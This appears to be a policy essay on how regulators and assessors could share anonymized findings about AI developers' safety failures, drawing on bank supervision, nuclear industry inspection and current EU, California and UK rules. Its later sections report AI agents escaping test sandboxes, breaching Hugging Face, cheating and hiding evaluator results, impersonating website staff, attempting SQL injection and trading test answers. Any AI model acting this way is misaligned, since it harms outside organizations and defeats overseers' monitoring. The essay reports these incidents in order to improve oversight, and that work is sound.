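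Companies changed their risk sections after the SEC wrote to industry leaders and peers, even when they had received no letter themselves. Information is a more likely explanation than shame. Comment letters are routine, and few customers or employees will read one, but a competitor can see exactly which sentence the SEC disliked and fix its own version before the next review. It may do so partly because it expects the same question, though it would still expect that question if the SEC removed the recipient's name.

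A company pays attention to a letter partly because it knows the recipient is a leader in its own industry, and removing the name would still lose that. A nameless finding would need other details to show its relevance, such as the firm's size or line of business, and each detail makes the firm easier to identify. Rewriting a few paragraphs also costs much less than rebuilding a bank's network or an AI company's monitoring system. The study is good evidence that firms read what a regulator sends to others, but weaker evidence that they will spend serious money because of it.

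Bills et al. found that auditors pass on the same lessons privately. An audit firm can see a client's SEC letter before the public does. The study looked at companies that probably needed to write down goodwill, the premium a company pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. Companies that had received no letter about goodwill were more likely to write it down if their audit firm had seen such a letter to another client. This didn't require public embarrassment, although the auditors had their own reasons to avoid trouble with the SEC.

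### The audit regulator's conditional secrecy

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to regulate auditors after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board must publish a report on each inspection of a firm that audits public companies. The reports name the audit firm but not the clients whose audits went wrong.

Each report has a public part on individual audits, including those in which the firm signed off without enough evidence. A second part, confidential at first, covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, the system by which it trains staff, supervises audits and catches mistakes. The regulator may publish these criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the regulator's satisfaction within 12 months, a rule the PCAOB (2026) restates in its latest report on KPMG.

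The PCAOB does carry out its threat to publish withheld criticisms. In March 2026 it released those from one earlier report (PCAOB 2026), and on September 1 it did so for two more (PCAOB 2026). Research on clients suggests that audit firms have reason to want to avoid this. In a 2010 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that audit firms' market shares did not change in response to the ordinary inspection reports. Albert Nagy found in 2014 that firms did lose market share once their quality-control criticisms became public. Both studies measured how clients reacted, so neither shows whether rival audit firms learned anything.

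The regulator gives a firm a year to fix its weaknesses before publishing its criticism. This is a clever way to get that firm to make repairs, because it can avoid embarrassment by doing what the regulator wants. But it is a poor way to teach other firms, because when a firm fixes a weakness in time, the public never sees the criticism. Other firms could use an example of a weakness and a repair that satisfied the inspectors. The regulator could publish an anonymized account of the weakness and the repair, and keep the threat of naming for firms that do nothing.

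The system is still in place, though under strain. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Meanwhile, the share of examined audits in which inspectors found serious deficiencies fell at the four largest audit firms, from 26 percent in the 2022 and 2023 cycles to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

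George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, does not believe that the firms improved that much in a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he estimates the odds that the latest fall was a sampling accident at 1 in 14,000. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings the staff had proposed, though he admits he is speculating about a confidential process. The PCAOB's staff reported improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026).

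Readers of the Federal Reserve's shrinking totals face the same puzzle, but Kramer had much more information. Because the reports he read name the firms, he could see that Ernst & Young's deficiency rate had dropped from 37 percent to 5 percent in two cycles. He could also compare the dates on the four reports and ask whether officials who once worked at Ernst & Young had stayed out of decisions about it. An anonymous summary would have hidden all of this, so naming firms helps outsiders check the regulator as well as the firms it oversees.

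More of the PCAOB's findings may soon start out confidential. The SEC has approved changes to the PCAOB's quality-control standard, which takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, its chairman argued for inspections that focus on quality control. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* cites press reports that the regulator may spend less time on individual audits and more on grading firms' quality-control systems. Unless Congress changes the 12-month rule, that would shift inspections toward findings the PCAOB must at first keep confidential.

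### Private inspection in the nuclear industry

The strongest case for keeping findings within an industry comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year because they understood that a disaster at the worst plant could close all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

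An INPO team visits each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced people on loan from other operators, watches the work, interviews staff and compares what it sees with the industry's standards of good practice. The company receives a report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5, neither of which is made public. But Rees described how chief executives learned each other's ratings at private meetings, which made a poor one a lasting embarrassment. A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO, considers the ratings when setting them.

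INPO also studies mishaps and equipment failures and sends the lessons to every operator. For the most important lessons, it issues recommendations that members must carry out, and its teams check on later visits whether they have. A bank supervisor should envy these checks, because they let INPO find out whether a plant that has only read about a fault has fixed it.

The industry's performance has improved greatly since then. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year; by the late 1990s it did so less than once. Reactors' output rose from under 60 percent of their potential to about 90 percent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. In the same period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its oversight, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets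 made idle days more expensive. All the operators also belonged to INPO, so there were no American plants outside it for comparison.

INPO's private warnings to the Philadelphia Electric Company got results only after the federal regulator had acted in public. For years INPO warned the company in confidence about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, and little changed. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left.

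Private inspectors can also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO, which had been evaluating the plant for two decades, had missed the damage, and so had federal inspectors.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

AI developers have a private channel, but so far it is much less developed than INPO. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

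The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a narrow scope keeps the information useful and the companies willing to take part. It also argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reporting does.

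AI companies have good reason to share working jailbreaks privately. The people who can block a jailbreak have the most use for it, and publishing it would help everyone else use it. Engineers at rival companies can exchange the actual prompts within days, while readers of *Supervisory Highlights* waited months for a description.

How much the members share is harder to establish. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dangerous biological and cyber requests. In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of items shared or an example of a company correcting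 a fault after hearing about it from another.

The most specific publicly known use of the Forum is partly commercial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by training others on their outputs. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a House subcommittee that such copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but the companies also already share a business interest in preventing the copying.

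Companies are harder to persuade to share faults that embarrass them, and the agreement lacks most of what gave INPO its influence. It provides for exchanging information but has no inspectors, ratings or insurance premiums attached. Its published examples concern models and attackers, so a developer that let staff skip a required safety review, for example, might see no reason to mention it. Developers outside the Forum receive nothing, although the Forum plans to try sharing with some of them. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public.

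Three of the members want to go further. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

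That last condition departs greatly from the model. FINRA works under the SEC, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. It examines them, disciplines some by name and publishes other examination findings without names. An AI body that copied the examinations would be much closer to INPO than the Forum is, but without a regulator behind it, it might have trouble with a case like Peach Bottom.

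### Choosing between them

The better choice depends on why a fault persists. If firms do not know about it, a clear anonymous account may be enough. If they know but keep putting off the repair, as seems to be true of many weaknesses in the CBEST reports, naming them is more likely to get it done. Private sharing suits details that would be dangerous to publish, but someone needs to check that members act on what they learn. A regulator can also combine these methods, as the CFPB has.

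| | Anonymous publication | Naming firms | Private sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Any firm that reads it, and the public, but not whose fault it was | Everyone, though the text may be more guarded | Members only, sometimes in more detail than anyone could publish |
| Who is pressed to act | Mainly firms that expect an examination | The named firm, peers that fear being next, and the regulator | Members, if someone inspects them and a bad result has consequences |
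| What it costs | Effort to disguise firms; outsiders cannot check repairs or the regulator's leniency | Lost customers or deposits for the named firm; disputes over findings | Outsiders can check very little; non-members miss the lessons; antitrust limits apply |

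## Who can examine AI developers and what they may publish

The CFPB has the legal power to examine firms, a duty to keep the results confidential and permission to publish summaries without names. In December 2026, no body that oversees AI developers had all three. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, has the strongest legal right to information. California has the clearest instruction to publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, has seen confidential material at four leading developers, but only with their consent.

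| Body | Power to look | Secrecy | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB, for comparison | Can examine firms by law | Examination records are confidential | May publish summaries that identify no one |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No specific provision for anonymized findings |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports; its reporting law includes no power to inspect | Reports are exempt from public records requests | Must produce a yearly anonymized report on incidents |
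| METR, in its 2026 pilot | Whatever each company agreed to show | Companies decided which nonpublic facts to release | Wrote its own public report within those limits |

### The breach of Hugging Face

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows which problems these arrangements catch and which they miss. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

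*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the account that a UN-mandated scientific panel published in September. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

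OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An examiner visiting that spring might have recorded two findings, one on the weak barriers between test runs and one on monitoring that allowed strange traffic to go unexplained for weeks. Either finding would have been worth sharing with other developers, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

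Other developers had similar problems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed the similar incidents that developers found that summer.

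This is good evidence that one AI company's failure can lead another to look for the same fault in its own records. It is less clear that an anonymous account would have had the same effect, because the breach made headlines and a company that did not check would have looked careless. But to know what to search for, Anthropic needed only a description of the failure, not OpenAI's name.

Reporting rules did little to spread the lesson of the breach. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes what happened under the two main reporting regimes. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry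 by developers. The public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and the companies that the developers' agents had broken into.

The brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data for them. Governments would also check that developers made the repairs they promised, and make sure that the lessons reached other companies. Sharing lessons this way is similar to bank supervisors' practice of publishing anonymized findings, although the investigations would still begin only after an incident or near miss.

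### What the EU can demand and what it can release

The EU's AI Office can already examine a developer before anything goes wrong. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

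The Act arranges these powers roughly in order of severity. The office can evaluate a model itself if the company's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

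So far the office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler describes supervision before then as very cooperative. Companies with models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Those duties include testing the models, reducing their risks, securing them and reporting serious incidents.

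The office also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. These channels could prove as useful as the formal requests, because a regulator that works from documents a company wrote about itself needs another way to learn what the company left out.

The Commission then used its powers to ask about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what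 the two companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

A bank examiner would ask these questions, but the companies may be able to challenge some of them. The original report, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office would have a much weaker claim to information about how developers use models before release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke out.

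Even on a broad reading, the powers fall short of a bank examination in one practical respect, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention visiting a company's offices or interviewing its engineers. An evaluation under Article 92 can show how a model behaves, but not necessarily whether anyone reads the alerts from the monitoring system. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers, which would help. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

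A second difficulty is the standard that examiners would apply. The CFPB's examiners could test the car loan servicers' conduct against a statutory definition of unfairness, but Martino Lena argues that the AI Office must often work with definitions and criteria that the developers wrote. In one of her examples, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An examiner might consider this a serious weakness, but could record it as a finding only if the company had failed to meet a rule or commitment. Martino Lena proposes that the office publish its own list of the points in a model's life at which developers make such judgments, and require each company to explain its choices against that list. The office could then see which companies were outliers, and would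 have comparable material for any summary it wanted to publish.

Article 78, the EU AI Act's confidentiality rule, limits what the Commission could publish. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. In particular, they must protect trade secrets and source code, the purposes of inspections and audits, and public and national security. The article does not affect any rights the authorities have to exchange information and issue warnings.

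Article 78 has no exception like the one that lets the CFPB publish, but that does not amount to a ban. The office could argue that a general account of a fault, with every company detail removed, reveals nothing that Article 78 protects. A developer's lawyers could reply that the account comes from confidential records and that the Act has no exception for it. An explicit exception would be safer, and until there is one, the office's lawyers may well prefer to publish guidance that mentions no findings.

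### California's annual report

California has the opposite problem. SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, creates an explicit duty to publish, but the state has very limited means of finding anything out. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

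According to the section on reporting, as reproduced by the legal reference site Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

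The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no reported injuries, which probably explains much of the officials' decision.

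From January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, treats that date as the deadline for the first report. The law does not separately require the office to inform other developers, but they will probably be able to read the reports because the listing has a place for a link to each one.

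Several features of the text could leave the report with little detail. The office could satisfy the word "aggregated" with a table of totals, and a full account of a single failure, like the CFPB's entry on missing car options, arguably would not count as aggregated. If few or no incidents qualified, the office would have almost nothing to add up. It must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

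That exclusion is stricter than the rule for the underlying reports. The office or the Attorney General may send an individual incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and need only "strongly consider" the same risks first. Officials may therefore receive details that the annual report must leave out. The public can't request the incident reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act.

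The annual report covers only critical safety incidents, so it omits the most useful material. Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, says developers must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Like an examination finding, a summary might describe a weak control before it fails, though the company writes it. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. California will be collecting information about possible faults at several developers, but the office has no instruction to tell any of them what the others' summaries have in common.

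Another clause could let developers send incident reports to the federal government instead of California. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses to follow that federal standard then complies with the California section, even if the standard doesn't require it to report to California. It would still break state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. But the annual report covers incidents that the California office has reviewed, so it might omit those reported only to the federal government.

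*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general design. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be wrong, so California lets companies choose their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. The report also says that the state must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI. Those are large gaps in a system that depends on verification. The reporting section lets the office review what companies send but gives it no power to inspect their records or question their staff, so findings based on those reports would rest much more on trust than on verification.

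### New York, Illinois, Washington and London

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Both require developers to publish frameworks for managing risk and to report safety incidents to state officials (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new oversight office that would assess large developers and issue annual reports. The oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also examines banks and insurers. New York may be the state best placed to borrow from bank supervision, because experienced examiners will work in the same department. The oversight office would still need the legal authority to examine a developer as closely as the department examines a bank.

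CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places Illinois's S.B. 315 in the same group of state measures, which all focus on getting developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A published framework helps an examiner because the state can hold the company to it, but the state can't tell from the framework whether the company follows it.

The federal government moved quickly in October 2026, but mostly without binding rules. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that an official began designing a process for doing so. NIST, NSA and CISA then issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

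The federal document defines a "control incident" much more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. It covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside the company. The actions of OpenAI's agents would appear to qualify easily. The agencies also define a near miss and note that one may reveal gaps in controls. Reports written to these definitions could contain much of the information required for a useful finding.

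But developers do not have to write them. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. A company can also be slow to learn of its own incidents. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. An examiner who asked about monitoring in August might have found that such a message would go unnoticed for weeks, and could have warned other developers to check their own monitoring.

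Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled staff, but it cannot compel access to advanced models and tests them only with the companies' cooperation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models or the disclosure of incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. The gaps include having no statutory powers of access, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no powers to halt a model's deployment.

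Those powers would give Britain most of what an examining authority needs. None of the ten headings covers what the authority should tell other developers about the faults it finds, although British financial regulators have shared this kind of information with firms in their CBEST reports for years. The committee can only make recommendations, and it acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, build most of the advanced models.

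### METR's pilot with four developers

The closest equivalent for AI developers to a bank supervisor's thematic review has come from METR, a private body. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

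Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared nonpublic information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. The exercise was broader than the usual evaluation because METR examined the companies' practices as well as their models. It was not tied to any product launch, and METR designed it to be repeatable at regular intervals.

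METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose, and could ask it to remove a fact or present it without naming the company. METR wrote a single public report from what remained. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and their comments led to minor edits, but they had no right to approve the report. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not ones that would hold out against a serious effort to stop them.

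METR's pilot resembled bank supervision in producing a confidential report for each firm and a public summary. But it gave companies much more control. Any company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. A bank cannot leave an examination because it dislikes the questions, and the CFPB does not ask a bank which facts it may use in an anonymous summary.

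METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide strong accountability. Because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell whether the four named developers were the only ones that started. Even if no company left, the option may have influenced the assessment, since an assessor that fears losing a participant has a reason to be gentle. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design and the judgments it made during the work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

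Some of these concessions matter less for an anonymized publication than for one that aims to hold companies to account. Bank supervisors also avoid comparing named firms, and developers can learn from a fault without knowing whose it was. The redactions are more worrying. METR says companies removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag these removals individually because they did not change its conclusions. That is a reasonable test for a report on the overall level of risk, but a developer looking for faults in its own monitoring might have needed those details.

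METR calls the pilot an excellent step toward a model that others could repeat, but wants clearer standards next time for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and its website now lists Amazon among the companies piloting risk assessments. More participants would help protect anonymity, since with only four companies readers may be able to guess which one a finding describes.

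### What Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors publish

Two of the companies in the pilot have since given assessors more permanent access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the same, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The arrangements that followed differ in how they divide access and in what the company can withhold from publication.

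Anthropic's announcement of October 15, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that six METR staff now have employee-like access, and compares them with the examiners whom bank supervisors station permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

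As written, METR's right to publish at Anthropic seems stronger than assessors' rights at OpenAI. OpenAI can redact confidential information, and because almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential in some sense, it could remove a great deal by reading that power broadly. Anthropic has less room to do this because it can make only narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements do involve more assessors, so a fault that one misses or plays down is more likely to be revealed by another. How the companies use these powers will matter more than the wording, and the best early evidence will be whether assessors publish things that the companies would plainly have preferred to keep private.

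Both arrangements improve on the pilot, in which companies had to approve nonpublic facts before METR could use them. But an assessor's access still depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing, whereas resident bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't end their stay. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that, at most AI developers, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They also point out that bank supervision began by agreement among the banks before statutes made it binding, so voluntary assessments of AI developers could also lead to binding rules.

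Reports from these arrangements will usually concern one identifiable company. To produce an anonymized finding, someone would have to combine what assessors learned at several developers. METR is an obvious candidate because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office. Article 78 covers what its staff learn in that work, while its agreements with the two companies govern what they learn there. METR could therefore find the same fault in both kinds of work but be free to describe only one of the two findings.

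## Which AI safety failures to publish

Examiners inside an AI developer would probably find more faults than they should publish. Some would be peculiar to one company, some would show an attacker where to start, and some would already be familiar to every head of security. A regulator needs a consistent way to choose, partly because a firm that suspects the regulator of picking its fault to embarrass it will be less open next time. Four questions cover most of what matters:

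1. Could other developers have the same fault?
2. Is there a check they could run or a repair they could make?
3. Can the regulator describe the fault without helping an attacker?
4. Can the regulator describe it without revealing the firm?

If all four answers are yes, the regulator should publish the cause, consequences and repair in full, leaving out only what would identify the firm. If the details would help an attacker or point to the firm, it can describe the weakness and how to check for it but say little about how the failure happened. If a fault is too dangerous to publish even in general terms, the regulator should tell only the developers that can fix it. In a few cases, it should name the firm.

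### What counts as a yes

A regulator could easily define "other developers" too narrowly. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. Many of the companies behind these tools have never trained a frontier model, but they test and run agents and can make some of the same mistakes as companies that have.

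Readers can check for a fault in their own systems only if the finding identifies its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes between causes in the system, such as its training data, causes in its surroundings, and errors in the agent's reasoning. In one example, testers got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive user information by sending an email with malicious instructions. A finding that reported only the leak would leave another company unsure whether to retrain its model or filter its email.

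The check also has to work. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic used AI agents to search its test transcripts for runs with internet access, because it had many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed the set containing the fourth incident, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. A developer that copied the original search might have wrongly concluded that it had no problem.

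*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers avoid helping attackers by publishing high-level or redacted summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. It also warns that the disclosed information could help misaligned models get around safety measures, a risk that bank supervisors have not had to consider. A model might learn a published finding from its training data or read it online while doing a task.

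The last question is often the hardest to answer with a yes, because there are so few frontier developers that readers may recognize a firm even without its name. The answer depends on how well the regulator can disguise the firm.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for benchmark answers, which did not exist, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs several well-known tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events that month, in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents did not get any private data.

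*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarizes that report and the one Trajectory published the same day. The agents searched for hidden parts of the site and posed as Epoch employees, using real names and job titles. They also tried an SQL injection, entering database commands into the site in the hope that it would run them. When Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, the agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back to it twice. Trajectory also admitted a gap in its oversight when a manager went on medical leave.

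An agent that tries to get past a website's security during an ordinary task has a fault that other developers' agents could plainly share. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on June 17, including a crude SQL injection that failed. The agents were apparently trying to answer a benchmark question about school counselors and bullying. An October entry in *Incident Investigations*, the research organization Transluce's log of agent activity on the public internet, reports that several other developers' models, including Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3, tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs. The entry does not establish that any succeeded.

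Developers could also search old test records for requests to websites outside the task, and confirm before each test that the task has a solution. To repair the fault, they could block the real site at the network level, since Trajectory's agents undid a redirection. According to Neely, Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterward. Trajectory's experience suggests also having a deputy monitor the test when the manager is away.

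An attacker would gain very little from reading the account, because SQL injection is decades old and Epoch's defenses held. A regulator should still leave out the hidden addresses the agents probed, at least until Epoch has checked them.

Both organizations have named themselves, so neither identity needs protecting. But if an examiner had found the episode first and the finding mentioned an organization that publishes benchmarks, readers could narrow the victim down to a handful of candidates, then perhaps ask around about who had been testing what. Other developers would need to know only that it was "an outside website." The finding should also leave out the medical leave, which is private and concerns someone colleagues would recognize. It could just say that the responsible manager was absent and nobody took over.

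With those changes, the regulator should publish the case in full. It could not guarantee anonymity, because Epoch could still publish its own account. Neely thinks the two reports were so candid because each organization knew that the other would publish. He acknowledges that two reports are limited evidence and that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open. An examiner would be more useful in cases where only the company that made the mistake knows what happened.

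### Flawed capability tests

Developers use capability tests partly to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, so a bad test can lead to a bad release decision. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says that in early September 2026, Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test.

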